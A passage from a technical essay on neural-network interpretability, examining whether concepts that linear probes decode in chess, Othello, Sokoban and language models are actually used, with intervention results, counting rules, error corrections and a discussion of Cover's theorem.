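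The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that chess and Othello networks use the board in their middle layers and make little use of the copy that remains at the end. Direct interventions in several networks support the claim about the middle layers. The evidence that the final copy is little used comes from failed edits in two eight-layer networks, one for Othello and one for chess, and is only indirect in the 24 chess models. Balogh and Jelasity have published their code and models, so another group could delete one piece at each of the 12 layers in all 24 networks and record which moves change. If edits at layers 3 to 7 failed there too, even with directions that suit each player's turn, that would be the first direct evidence that most of these networks do not use the board.

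## Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The experiments on pins, board squares and look-ahead used different networks and different measures, so their effect sizes cannot be compared. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024, revised 2025), Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave applied the same test to four concepts from one network. Probes could read all four to some extent. Editing the planned direction of a box worked about half the time, while editing any of the other three worked less than 8% of the time.

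### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels in this study have four boxes, four targets and at most 8 × 8 squares to move in.

The agent is a small network with 1.29 million parameters. It learned by trial and error over two billion steps. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed, and lost 0.1 for every step. It has no tree search, and nobody gave it a model of the rules. It solves 99.3% of ordinary levels and 42.8% of the hardest set.

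The agent's network has three main layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel holds one activation for every square of the grid. The network runs through these layers three times before each move. It is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one move to the next and can build a plan gradually. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels raised the share it solved from 76.6% to 81.3%.

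### Editing a square

The researchers trained linear probes to predict four things about a square: which way the agent will push a box from it, which way the agent will move there, whether it holds the next box the agent will move, and whether it holds the next target the agent will fill. The box-direction probe could predict at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance.

To edit a concept, they changed the activations h of a square by

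h′ = h + p̂ max(0, α − h · p), with p̂ = p / ‖p‖²

Here p holds the probe's weights and α is the target score. The formula adds just enough to reach α, and adds nothing if the score is already that high. Suppose a square has activations h = (1, −1), the probe has weights p = (2, 1), and α is 6. The score h · p is 1, which is 5 too low. Since ‖p‖² = 5, p̂ is (0.4, 0.2), and adding 5p̂ to h gives h′ = (3, 0), which scores 6. For the two direction concepts, the researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero so that the square no longer indicated the old move.

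The test used about 24,000 examples from standard benchmark levels. An edit succeeded if the agent then did what the edit specified instead of what it had been about to do. The average effect is the success rate over all the alternatives tried. The best case counts an example as a success if any of its alternatives worked, because some alternatives are impossible, such as walking into a wall.

| Concept | Probe's F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
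|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100. The next box was slightly easier to decode than the agent's direction, but editing it had less effect by both measures. Box direction's F1 score was only 12 points higher than the next box's, but editing it had nine times the average effect.

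A two-point difference in F1 means little here, because some concepts are easier to guess than others. With four boxes left to place, a rule that marked all of them as "next" would score 40, and with three left it would score 50. If the agent spent equally long on each box, the rule would score about 57 over the whole level. The same arithmetic applies to targets, so the next-target probe, at 54.3, may be no better than marking every empty target. The probes were not trained to maximise F1, so this one may have picked up more than which targets are empty, but the next target is a doubtful example of a decodable concept.

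### Why the weak effects may be too low

An edit to one square leaves the old plan in place everywhere else. If the experimenter marks a second box as next, the first box is still marked, and the planned path still leads to it. The network can restore the original plan from the unedited squares. A stronger edit doesn't solve this, because large changes destabilise the agent.

In a nearly empty level, the researchers edited the box direction for four moves, and the agent followed each edit. When they stopped, it computed a shorter route and took that instead. So even with the concept that had the largest effect, they had to keep editing to control the agent.

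Agent direction had a much clearer effect in another simple level, where one box stood next to a target and the agent could reach it by two equally good paths. Editing the agent's direction on the first step determined which path it took. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that the agent relies mainly on box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance. The average in the table may be low because it mixes many situations in which agent direction doesn't matter with a few in which it does.

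### Value, pacing and the next action

The appendix reports probes for three further properties. The easiest to decode was the output of the value head, the agent's estimate of the points it will still earn. A linear probe explained 97.7% to 99.7% of its variation, depending on the layer. The value head helps to train the agent, but a separate policy head chooses the moves, so this result doesn't show that the estimate affects them. The researchers suspect that the probe indirectly counts the squares the agent will step on, since each step carries the same penalty. The probe did almost as well when they first averaged each channel over the whole board, which fits that explanation.

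The second property was pacing, in which the agent walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Pacing seems to give the network time to improve its plan. When the researchers replaced these circles with an equal number of forced pauses, the agent's next 30 or more steps were unchanged in at least 60% of levels. A probe for whether the agent was pacing had an F1 score of only 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always predicting pacing, and the researchers conclude that the network doesn't represent pacing. On hard levels, box plans are less accurate when a circle begins than at comparable moments (F1 of 51 against 68), so the probe's small advantage may come from detecting an unfinished plan.

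Probes for the next action had F1 scores of 91.9 for down, 85.0 for left and 92.2 for right. Single channels matched the probes for left and right, so the network stores these two actions almost separately. Editing those channels in later experiments confirmed that the network uses them.

### Concepts that summarise a used concept

If a network stores the squares the agent will cross, a probe can also decode how many steps remain and roughly how many points the agent will earn, even if no part of the network computes these quantities. The same may be true of the next box to move, because a plan that shows which box will move in the next few steps already identifies it.

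Editing a summary can fail even when the network uses every activation the probe reads. Suppose four activations at a box's square give the strength of the plan to push it up, down, left or right soon. The next box has (0, 0, 0, 8), and a box that the agent will move much later has (0, 0, 0, 0). A probe with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) scores them 8 and 0, so it correctly identifies the next box. Using the formula with α = 8 to make the later box next adds 2 to each of its activations, giving (2, 2, 2, 2). The probe now scores both boxes 8, but the edited plan is to push the later box in all four directions at once, which the agent can't do.

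In this example, the next box counts as unused because changing it doesn't have the predicted effect. But the network has only the plan, which it uses, and the probe gets the next box by adding up parts of that plan. An experimenter could test for this by editing the plan itself, here to (0, 0, 0, 8), and checking whether the agent goes to the other box.

A second study of the same type of agent gives a likely example of a concept that can be decoded but isn't used. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. The probes used all the activations in a layer but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The researchers attribute the small advantage to the plan stored on the squares. A probe can only partly infer future actions from this plan because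 it often contains several paths and doesn't show which the agent will follow first.

### A test that reversed the ranking

Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's path and the boxes' routes, and found that editing the agent's path worked better. They had trained their own agent with the same three-layer design. For each square, their probes read the direction from which the agent will next enter the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. A fifth label, "never", is for squares where this won't happen again.

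The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The unedited agent took the short option. They then added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with randomly initialised probes of similar size.

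| Edited layer | Agent's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between probes. Because there were only two routes, an edit that merely disrupts the short one can send the agent along the other. The trained probes still did far better in every layer, especially for the agent's path.

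The levels probably explain much of the reversal. In the first set, the agent had to choose a path before it reached any box, so its own direction mattered. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used ordinary positions, where the agent is often pushing a box and the box's direction largely determines the agent's. Bush and colleagues also edited many squares and repeated the edits, which left less of the old plan intact. When they left out the "never" edits, success fell in both sets of levels, but much more for the agent's path. Editing a single square would therefore probably understate the use of agent direction more than the use of box direction.

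The effect of editing also depended on the layer. Box direction was easiest to decode at layer 2, with an average F1 score of about 93 over the five labels, compared with 87 at layers 1 and 3. But editing it worked best at layer 3. The difference was larger in another set of levels, where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into the entrance of a corridor it still needed to use. Without extra computation time, the agent solved none of these levels. Editing the box's direction at layer 3 often let it succeed, but the same edit at layer 2 did no better than the random control.

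In the chess and Othello networks trained on transcripts, edits worked best at an earlier layer than the one where concepts could be decoded best. In the Sokoban agent, edits worked best at a later layer than decoding did, probably because the network feeds its last layer's output back into its first layer on the next pass, so a late edit can still change the plan.

### Which channels the network reads

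In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study. They found 20 that mark where a box will be pushed in a particular direction and 10 that do the same for the agent's moves. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later ones. The researchers could then edit these channels directly instead of moving all the activations along a probe's direction.

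In 10,000 examples scored by the best-case rule, editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits made with the probe. For agent direction, switching from the probe to the channels raised success from 20.7% to 53.2%, so much of the earlier weakness came from the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, so the edits changed unrelated activations. Their general conclusion, that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one, fits agent direction much better than box direction, where the two methods gave almost the same result.

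Even the 53.2% figure probably understates how much the network uses agent direction. The test included cases where the agent was pushing a box, but the researchers say the agent channels affect the move only when it isn't. The connections between channels help explain why. The network copies a box's planned path into the agent channels, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. It also uses the agent channels to work out how to walk to a box. Another set of channels combines the box and agent plans into the next action. Editing that set changed the move in 98.9% of examples, and editing the channels that pass the action to the output changed it in 99.7%.

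This analysis doesn't settle whether the agent encodes the next box separately or the probe infers it from the short-term box plans. The researchers found no group of channels devoted to the next box, which is consistent with the probe inferring it. But they also can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box for another, and the 21 channels that remain unlabelled could include a separate signal for the next box. One way to find out would be to swap the short-term plans of two boxes. If the agent then switched boxes, the plans would be enough to determine which box comes next, and no separate encoding would be needed to explain the probe's reading.

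## What share of decodable concepts goes unused

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues edited four concepts in the Sokoban agent, and editing three of them had little effect, which would put the unused share at 75%. The share is very different in other networks, and most decodable concepts can't be counted as used or unused because nobody has edited the activations. The table counts each concept once per network, not once per square of the board.

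| System | Concepts decoded | Tested by intervention | Little effect | Output measured | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Over 100 | 0 | Unknown | None | Nobody edited the activations |
| Two Go networks | 30 terms, plus board patterns | 0 | Unknown | None | Labels from comments are noisy |
| Hex agent | 9 | 0 | Unknown | Tests of play | An agent could pass without the encoding |
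| Stockfish | 6 | 0 (6 withheld from training) | 1 of those withheld | Playing strength | Retraining does not test an encoding |
| Leela Zero, ladder breakers | 1 | 1 | 0 | Move probability | Du knew beforehand that breakers changed its play |
| Leela Chess Zero, future moves | 4 | 4 | 2 (opponent's replies) | Odds of the first move | Removing a reply might raise the odds |
| DeepMind chess transformer, pins | 1 | 1 | 0 by value, 1 by move | Value and recommended move | A placebo had a larger effect |
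| Othello-GPT, board squares | 1 | 1 | 0 | Legal moves | Edits to the last layers fail |
| Chess transcript networks, squares and player skill | 2 | 2 | 0 | Legal moves, win rate | Skill mattered little from the normal opening |
| 24 chess transcript networks, squares | 1 | 0 | Most networks, on indirect evidence | Illegal moves | Probes read only the last layer |
| Sokoban agent, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 3 | The agent's actions | Each edit left the rest of the plan in place |
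| Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 0 | Route taken | Random directions often worked too |
| Maia-2 | 172 | Steering, averages only | Unknown | Best moves | Positions chosen for blunders |
| BERT, last layer | 6 | 6 | 2 | Word prediction | Deletions removed too much |
| Gemma-2, truth | 1 | 1 | 0 | True or false answers | One layer and one task |
| Robot arm, task progress | 1 | 1 | 1 | The arm's actions | One direction, one strength |

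Researchers have edited 15 concepts in the game networks, and editing 5 or 6 of them (33% to 40%) had little effect, depending on which output is used to judge pins. Quoting that share would be a mistake because the chess, Go and Hex catalogues contain more than 150 further concepts that nobody has tested this way. The unused share of all these concepts could be anywhere from about 4%, if the networks use every untested concept, to about 95%, if they use none of them.

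### A counting rule

An entry in a proper count would be one concept in one trained network, read at one layer and tested on one output. The researcher would write down the list of concepts before training any probes, then drop those that do not beat the controls at the chosen layer. The next step is to edit each remaining concept at that layer and compare the effect with that of an equally large edit along a placebo direction. A concept counts as used if its effect exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, and otherwise as unused. If the same kind of edit has never worked for any concept at that layer, the result is undetermined. Then

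unused share = unused / (used + unused)

with the number of undetermined concepts reported alongside it.

Changing only the threshold for counting a concept as used can move the unused share from none to all. The table shows the Sokoban results under several thresholds, applied either to the average effect or to the best case, in which one successful alternative is enough.

| "Little effect" means below | Unused, average rule | Unused, best-case rule |
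|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 10% | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 15% | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 20% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 25% | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 50% | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

A fair argument for the best-case rule is that the average rule counts an edit as failed when the agent avoids ruining the level. In another version of the same study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that edits to a box's direction seemed to work only when they did not push the box somewhere it could never leave.

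But the best-case rule also gives each concept more chances. The average covers about 24,000 tests and the best case about 8,000 examples, so each example had three alternatives. If each alternative independently had a 4.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 13.2% of examples, exactly the best-case figure for the next target. The same calculation gives 15.6% for the next box and 19.8% for the agent's direction, close to the reported 15.1% and 20.7%. The higher best-case scores therefore add hardly any evidence that the network uses these three weak concepts. A 10% threshold under the average rule corresponds to about 27% under the best-case rule.

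In BERT, too, the number of properties with little effect depends on the threshold. Each property's effect here is the damage from deleting it minus the damage from deleting random directions. In the 2020 experiment, only the two phrase boundaries, out of six properties, had effects below one percentage point. Named entities (9.5 points) and dependency labels (5.2) had larger effects, but still below ten points, so four of the six fall below a ten-point threshold. Of the three properties retested with LEACE, none falls below one point and two fall below ten.

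The unused share is hard to measure because concepts don't seem to fall into two clear groups, one with large effects and one with none. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) scored how well directions for relations between broader and narrower categories controlled the words that four language models predicted. In most settings, the scores were spread between 0.35 and 0.7. One model, Qwen3 14B, often had reasonable probe accuracy but low control, so the share found in one model may not hold for another.

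The choice of layer affects both how many concepts qualify as decodable and how many of those appear unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision network that counts the objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations for the parts of the image containing objects, but patching those activations had little effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, activations for the same parts did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. A researcher testing the final layer would therefore classify the object count as decodable but unused. At a middle layer, it might not qualify as decodable and would be left out of the calculation, even though the network uses it there. Something similar could happen in chess, since Lomasov and colleagues found that strategic concepts became harder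 to read in deeper layers.

It is better to report a share for each layer, and separately the share of concepts that have no effect at any layer. Pooling the layers does not solve the problem, because Othello-GPT's board would be counted up to eight times, sometimes as used and sometimes as unused.

Whether any concept counts as unused can depend on which of the network's outputs is measured. The pins in *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* and the look-ahead in Leela's forgotten puzzles would both count as unused if the measure were chosen moves, but not if it were values or probabilities.

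### How little four concepts can show

Suppose we accept the average rule and the 10% threshold, so that three of four concepts are unused. If the true share in some larger population of concepts is p, the chance of finding at least three unused in a sample of four is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

With three of four concepts unused, the exact 95% interval for the underlying share, p, runs from 19% to 99%. The chance of finding three or more unused is 2.5% when p is 0.194, and the chance of finding three or fewer, 1 − p⁴, is 2.5% when p is 0.994. Under the best-case rule with the same threshold, none of the four is unused, and the interval is 0% to 60%. For BERT, where two of six concepts are unused, it is 4% to 78%. All three intervals include every share between 19% and 60%, so results that look contradictory can still come from the same underlying share. Estimating a share near 75% to within ten points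 would take roughly 80 concepts.

These intervals are also too narrow, because they assume the concepts are independent random draws. The next box to move probably follows from the plan for the boxes, so the Sokoban study may contain fewer than four independent data points.

### Correcting for errors in the test

Interventions sometimes give the wrong answer. Let u be the chance that a test labels an unused concept unused, and s the chance that it labels a used concept used. If the true unused share is t, the observed share will be

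observed share = t × u + (1 − t) × (1 − s)

The first term covers concepts that are unused and correctly labelled. The second covers used concepts that the test missed. Solving for t gives

true share = (observed share + s − 1) / (u + s − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the observed share is 75% and u is 0.9, the true share is (0.75 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 70% when s is 0.6, and 50% when s is 0.4.

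| Chance of detecting a used concept (s) | True share if u = 1 | True share if u = 0.9 | True share if u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 75% | 83% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 79% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 58% | 70% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying because an intervention that detects only a quarter of the concepts a network uses would lead a researcher to observe 75% unused, even if the network used every concept. The formula can also give impossible results, such as 175% when u and s are both 0.6. Such a result means that either the assumed error rates are wrong or the sample was unlucky.

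The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by u + s − 1. With u = 0.9 and s = 0.6, it doubles that error. Applying the formula to the two ends of the interval for three out of four gives −41% and 119%, so after allowing for a plausible rate of error, the Sokoban result is consistent with any share from 0% to 100%.

### What error rates are realistic

No published study measures u and s directly. That would require many concepts whose use or disuse researchers had established by some other means. The nearest substitutes are the studies that check whether an intervention does what it should to the activations. Canby and colleagues combine their two scores, completeness (C) and preservation of other information (P), into one measure of reliability:

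reliability = 2CP / (C + P)

Reliability is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing preserves everything, but its completeness is zero, so its reliability is also zero. In BERT's last layer, iterative projection scores 0.33 and 0.78, which gives a reliability of 0.46.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to two other language models, Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The table shows each method's reliability at the last layer when it edits whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. AlterRep is the method that made BERT choose the wrong verb form. FGSM (in one step) and PGD (in several) push the activations until a probe reads the opposite value. HDMI is the paper's own method.

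| Method | BERT | Llama-3-8B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 0.46 | Not tested | Not tested |
| AlterRep | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| HDMI | Not tested | 0.87 | 0.89 |

No method that relies on a probe scored well in all three models, and the task matters just as much as the model. On Llama, FGSM's reliability ranged from 0.10 to 1.00 across sets of sentences that tested different points of grammar. A method that worked for one concept in one network may therefore be a poor test for a different concept or network.

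HDMI scores high, but it is not the best test of whether a model uses a concept. It follows the gradient that raises the score of one word, such as "are", and lowers the score of another, such as "is". At the last layer, this amounts to adding the output weights for "are" and subtracting those for "is", which would change the verb even in a model with no encoding of grammatical number. HDMI's edits are guaranteed to work, like the gradient directions in Leela. HDMI is useful for controlling a model, but its u as a test of use would be close to zero.

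Completeness and preservation indicate which errors are likely, but they are not error rates. Incomplete edits lower s, and edits that disturb other information lower u. But a completeness of 0.33 does not imply an s of 0.33, because a partial edit may still change the output enough to pass the threshold.

Better evidence about s comes from concepts that a network is known to use. *Pretty Linear Liars* has two, the birth year of a named person in Llama-2-7B and a set of hidden probabilities in a small transformer. Editing along directions from ordinary least-squares probes failed in both cases. For birth year, the average squared error after the edit was 13.7, the same as with no edit, whereas using a ridge probe reduced it to 7.1. Testing a probe on new data does not always reveal the problem. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe predicted unseen examples about ten times better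 than the ridge probe, yet editing along its direction did almost nothing. So s was 0 out of 2 with least-squares probes and 2 out of 2 with ridge probes. The second figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the ridge penalty by its effect on the output. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of language models on an artificial search task, makes the same point about steering, that the direction a probe finds may not be the best one to push along even if the model's reasoning involves it.

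The Sokoban agent adds two more concepts, the boxes' directions and its own, and later edits to individual channels confirmed that it uses both. The original test, with the average rule and a 10% threshold, detected only the boxes' directions, so s was 1 out of 2, with an exact interval of 1% to 99%. For edits to single squares along a probe's direction, an s of 0.4 to 0.6 seems realistic. For edits that replace a value at a well-chosen layer, as in Othello, s is probably above 0.8.

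The value of u depends on how specific the prediction is. In Sokoban, an edit counted only if the agent did what the edit specified. General disruption would rarely cause that, so u = 0.9 is reasonable. A test that counts any change in output will have a much lower u, as the placebo for pins and the withdrawn reading in *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* suggest. With u = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the best single estimate for Sokoban is 63%, though the data hardly constrain it.

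### Which concepts get tested

Even a perfect test would give a misleading share if researchers applied it to an unrepresentative set of concepts. Suppose a network has 100 decodable concepts and uses 40 of them. If researchers are three times as likely to test a used concept as an unused one, the expected share of unused concepts among those tested is 60 / (60 + 3 × 40), or 33%, instead of 60%.

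Researchers tend to test concepts they expect to matter, as Du did with ladders. *Decodability is Not Causality* began with a truth direction that "is itself behaviorally causal", so counting it as a used concept doesn't help estimate the share that goes unused. Lin and colleagues ranked the features of a Leela network by their effect on the move probabilities and ran further checks on a random ten of the top 100, so none of the ten could have turned out to be unused. Board squares have also become a standard test case, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) used them again to check a new kind of probe.

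The Sokoban researchers chose concepts that seemed likely to encode steps in a plan, which makes the three weak effects more surprising. But they trained seven kinds of probe and included only four in the table of causal effects. They left out the next action, which the network was later found to use, so including it would have lowered the share of unused concepts.

Selection can also favor reports of unused concepts, because showing that a network doesn't use something it encodes makes a more interesting paper than showing yet again that a chess network uses its encoding of the board. Nobody knows whether this bias is stronger than the opposite one, because failed and unremarkable tests mostly go unpublished.

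The choice of positions can also bias a count. Jiao and colleagues report that at low skill settings, Maia-2's moves failed to deal with the relevant concept in 93.7% of cases, for instance by leaving a threatened piece undefended. The researchers selected positions where the network blunders at low settings and measured the rate only at settings where it still chose a wrong move, so this figure is not an unused share, and the rate in ordinary positions is unknown. Steering the relevant features also lowered the rate to 48.6%, compared with 83.8% for random features.

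The unused share depends on which concepts are listed, and the most basic problem is that there is no natural list to sample from. Human chess terms are the properties that people found worth naming, usually because they help to judge a position, so a network that plays well is more likely to use them than an arbitrary property of the board. But anyone can invent further concepts, as Pálsson and Björnsson did with five pawns on dark squares. If a probe can read every square, then the number of white pawns on any set of squares is also decodable, and a board has 2⁶⁴ such sets. The network will use almost none of these counts. On a list of such counts, the unused share approaches 100%, while on a list of things the rules of the game refer to, it may be close to zero.

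### Weak evidence or a good guide

This partly explains why researchers disagree about how useful a good probe score is. Barez and colleagues say that probing alone "generally does not provide actionable mechanistic understanding", and they exclude it from their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that, in two small language models, the features responsible for a probe's score were mostly different from those that determined the generated text.

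The studies of Othello and chess transcripts, and those of Sokoban plans, suggest instead that networks use most of the concepts that can be decoded from them. Researchers found a concept with a probe, edited it, and usually got the behaviour they had predicted. Balogh and Jelasity disagree about board squares, but their evidence is indirect and comes from the last layer.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides address different questions. The sceptics' main claim is that decodability does not imply use. One good counterexample is enough to prove this, and it would still be true if networks used 95% of what probes can read. The more favourable results come from a narrow range of concepts. A network that predicts legal moves from a transcript has to track what is on each square, and an agent that pushes boxes needs some plan for where they go. Evidence that networks use these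 concepts gives little reason to expect that AlphaZero uses Stockfish's formula for king safety.

Results can differ between models even for the same kind of concept. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on both images and text, and probes were informative in both. In Chameleon-7B, an edit along one direction at layer 5 had the predicted spatial effect of 33.2 percentage points. In BAGEL, the corresponding edit had no significant effect, and neither did edits along several directions at once.

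The sceptics are right that a probe score by itself is evidence of use only to the extent that used concepts are easier to decode than unused ones. Suppose probes can decode 95% of the concepts a network uses and 60% of those it doesn't. If a concept has an even chance of being used, decoding it raises that chance only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. The 60% is invented, but the concepts withheld from Stockfish suggest that probes can easily decode information a network had no reason to learn. In the successful cases, most of the confidence that the network uses the concept should come from knowing that the task requires it.

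### A prior for a newly decoded concept

The first column of figures below gives rough judgements of the chance that a game network uses a new concept, at the layer where a probe found it, to set its move probabilities. The data are too thin to calculate these starting estimates. The other two columns give the updated chance after one intervention, with u = 0.9 and s = 0.6.

| Newly decoded concept | Chance of use before a test | After little effect | After a clear effect |
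|---|---|---|---|
| Something the task requires, such as the contents of a square, read at a middle layer | 85% | 72% | 97% |
| A familiar tactical or strategic concept, such as a pin or king safety | 50% | 31% | 86% |
| A summary of other encoded information, or something readable only at the last layer | 25% | 13% | 67% |

In the middle row, the probability that the concept is used and the edit fails is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the probability that it is unused and the edit fails is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. After a failed edit, the probability that the concept is used is therefore 0.2 / 0.65, or 31%. When an edit to a board square fails, the most likely explanation is still a bad edit, but when an edit to the next target fails, the concept is probably unused, or at least not stored in the form the probe reads.

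If a probe decodes a concept much more accurately from the trained network than from the raw board or an untrained network, that should raise the estimated chance that the network uses the concept, even before anyone runs an intervention. The estimate should also rise a little if the network's mistakes match the probe's, for example if the network plays as if a piece were pinned when the probe wrongly detects a pin.

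The estimate should fall if a probe can read the concept just as well from a network that had no training incentive to learn it, or if the concept follows from simpler things the network encodes. It should fall much further if an edit fails even though the same method has worked for another concept at the same layer of the same network. That success shows the method can work there, which raises s. If s were 0.9 instead of 0.6, a failed edit would lower the estimate for a familiar chess concept from 50% to 10%.

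## Why networks carry information they do not use

A network can carry information without using it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves this with a classifier whose output depends on one variable while its activations also record another. The same seems to happen in brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites research on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

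An explanation of unused information has to cover both how it got into a layer and why training did not remove it. Most of the explanations below cover only one of these, so explaining a single unused concept may take two.

### The input already contains it

Transformers preserve almost all the information in their input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts give a language model different final activations, before and after training, except at weights that random initialization and gradient descent have zero probability of producing. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, and billions of tests on six models found no exception. The researchers could also reconstruct the exact text from one layer's activations by trying possible next tokens until one matched. The chess and Othello models trained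 on transcripts are of the same general type, so their activations should determine the whole game so far, and therefore every concept that can be defined on the board.

A linear probe can recover a good deal of this, though not all, even when the weights are random. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found that the probes' error in recognising handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), a linear classifier sorting photographs into 1,000 classes got 3.4% right from about 150,000 raw pixel values and 10.3% right from 4,096 activations of untrained networks.

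The queen advantage shows how random weights can help. As before, let q and r record whether White and Black have a queen. A linear probe needs more than these two numbers, so add a single activation with arbitrary weights:

z = max(0, 0.9q + 0.7r − 0.8)

q is 1 if White has a queen and 0 if not, and r is the same for Black. z is 0.1 if only White has a queen, 0.8 if both players do, and 0 otherwise. Within rounding, the sum 1.29q + r − 2.86z is then 1 when exactly one player has a queen and 0 otherwise. A probe can find these three weights even though z was not trained.

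#### Cover's theorem

The number of activations matters too. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considered N points in d dimensions and all 2ᴺ ways to give each point one of two labels. The points must be in general position, which means that any d of them are linearly independent. The number of labelings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

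C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labeling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side.

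For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labelings. When N = 2d, the bracket always contains exactly half of the terms for N − 1, and by symmetry half of their total, so half of all labelings are separable. For a layer with 768 activations, the change around that point is abrupt:

| Labelled points | Share of all labelings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 768 | 100% |
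| 1,450 | 99% |
| 1,536 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 5% |
| 1,700 | 0.003% |

A probe's perfect fit to 1,000 positions is therefore no evidence of anything, since the probe would almost certainly have fitted labels chosen by coin flips too. A probe trained on coin flips would be right half the time on new positions. In Cover's report, a new point is ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training points put it on one side and some put it on the other. With 2d training points in a high-dimensional space, nearly every new point is ambiguous. Even with ten training points per dimension, about one new point in nine is ambiguous by the same counting formula, if the labels are chosen at random from the separable labelings.

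To be accurate on new positions, a probe needs more than the capacity to fit its training examples. The concept must also depend on the input simply enough that those examples determine the answers for new positions. Queen advantage has only four cases, according to whether each side has a queen, so a probe that gets all four right is right about every position. With labels assigned by coin flip, every position is a separate case, so the training labels don't help predict new ones. *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function* (2021) uses Cover's theorem to explain why untrained networks do so well as baselines, but the theorem is about capacity, so it is at best part of the explanation.

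If the input alone explains a probe's success, a probe on an untrained network of the same shape should do about as well. This was true of piece counts in AlphaZero. Probes for the third move in Leela and for the board in chess transcript models did worse on untrained networks, so training must have made those concepts easier to decode.

### Training does not reward deletion

Take the earlier network that computes 2 × material and also stores the number of pawns on dark squares. Now let it learn its weights. It stores a × material and b × pawns, and its output is

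output = u × (a × material) + v × (b × pawns)

The correct output is 2 × material. If both inputs have an average of zero and a variance of 1, and don't correlate, half the average squared error is

loss = ½(ua − 2)² + ½(vb)²

The gradient for b is v²b, and the gradient for v is b²v. Once v reaches zero, both gradients are zero. The output then doesn't depend on the pawns, and the loss no longer depends on whether the network stores them.

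How much of the pawn count remains in the activations depends on the starting weights. With very small training steps, b² − v² stays constant. If training starts from b = 1 and v = 0.5, the difference is 0.75, so v falls to 0 while b stops at √0.75, or about 0.87. The pawn count keeps 87% of its original strength, and a probe can still read it perfectly. If training starts from b = 0.5 and v = 1, b falls to 0 and the pawn count disappears.

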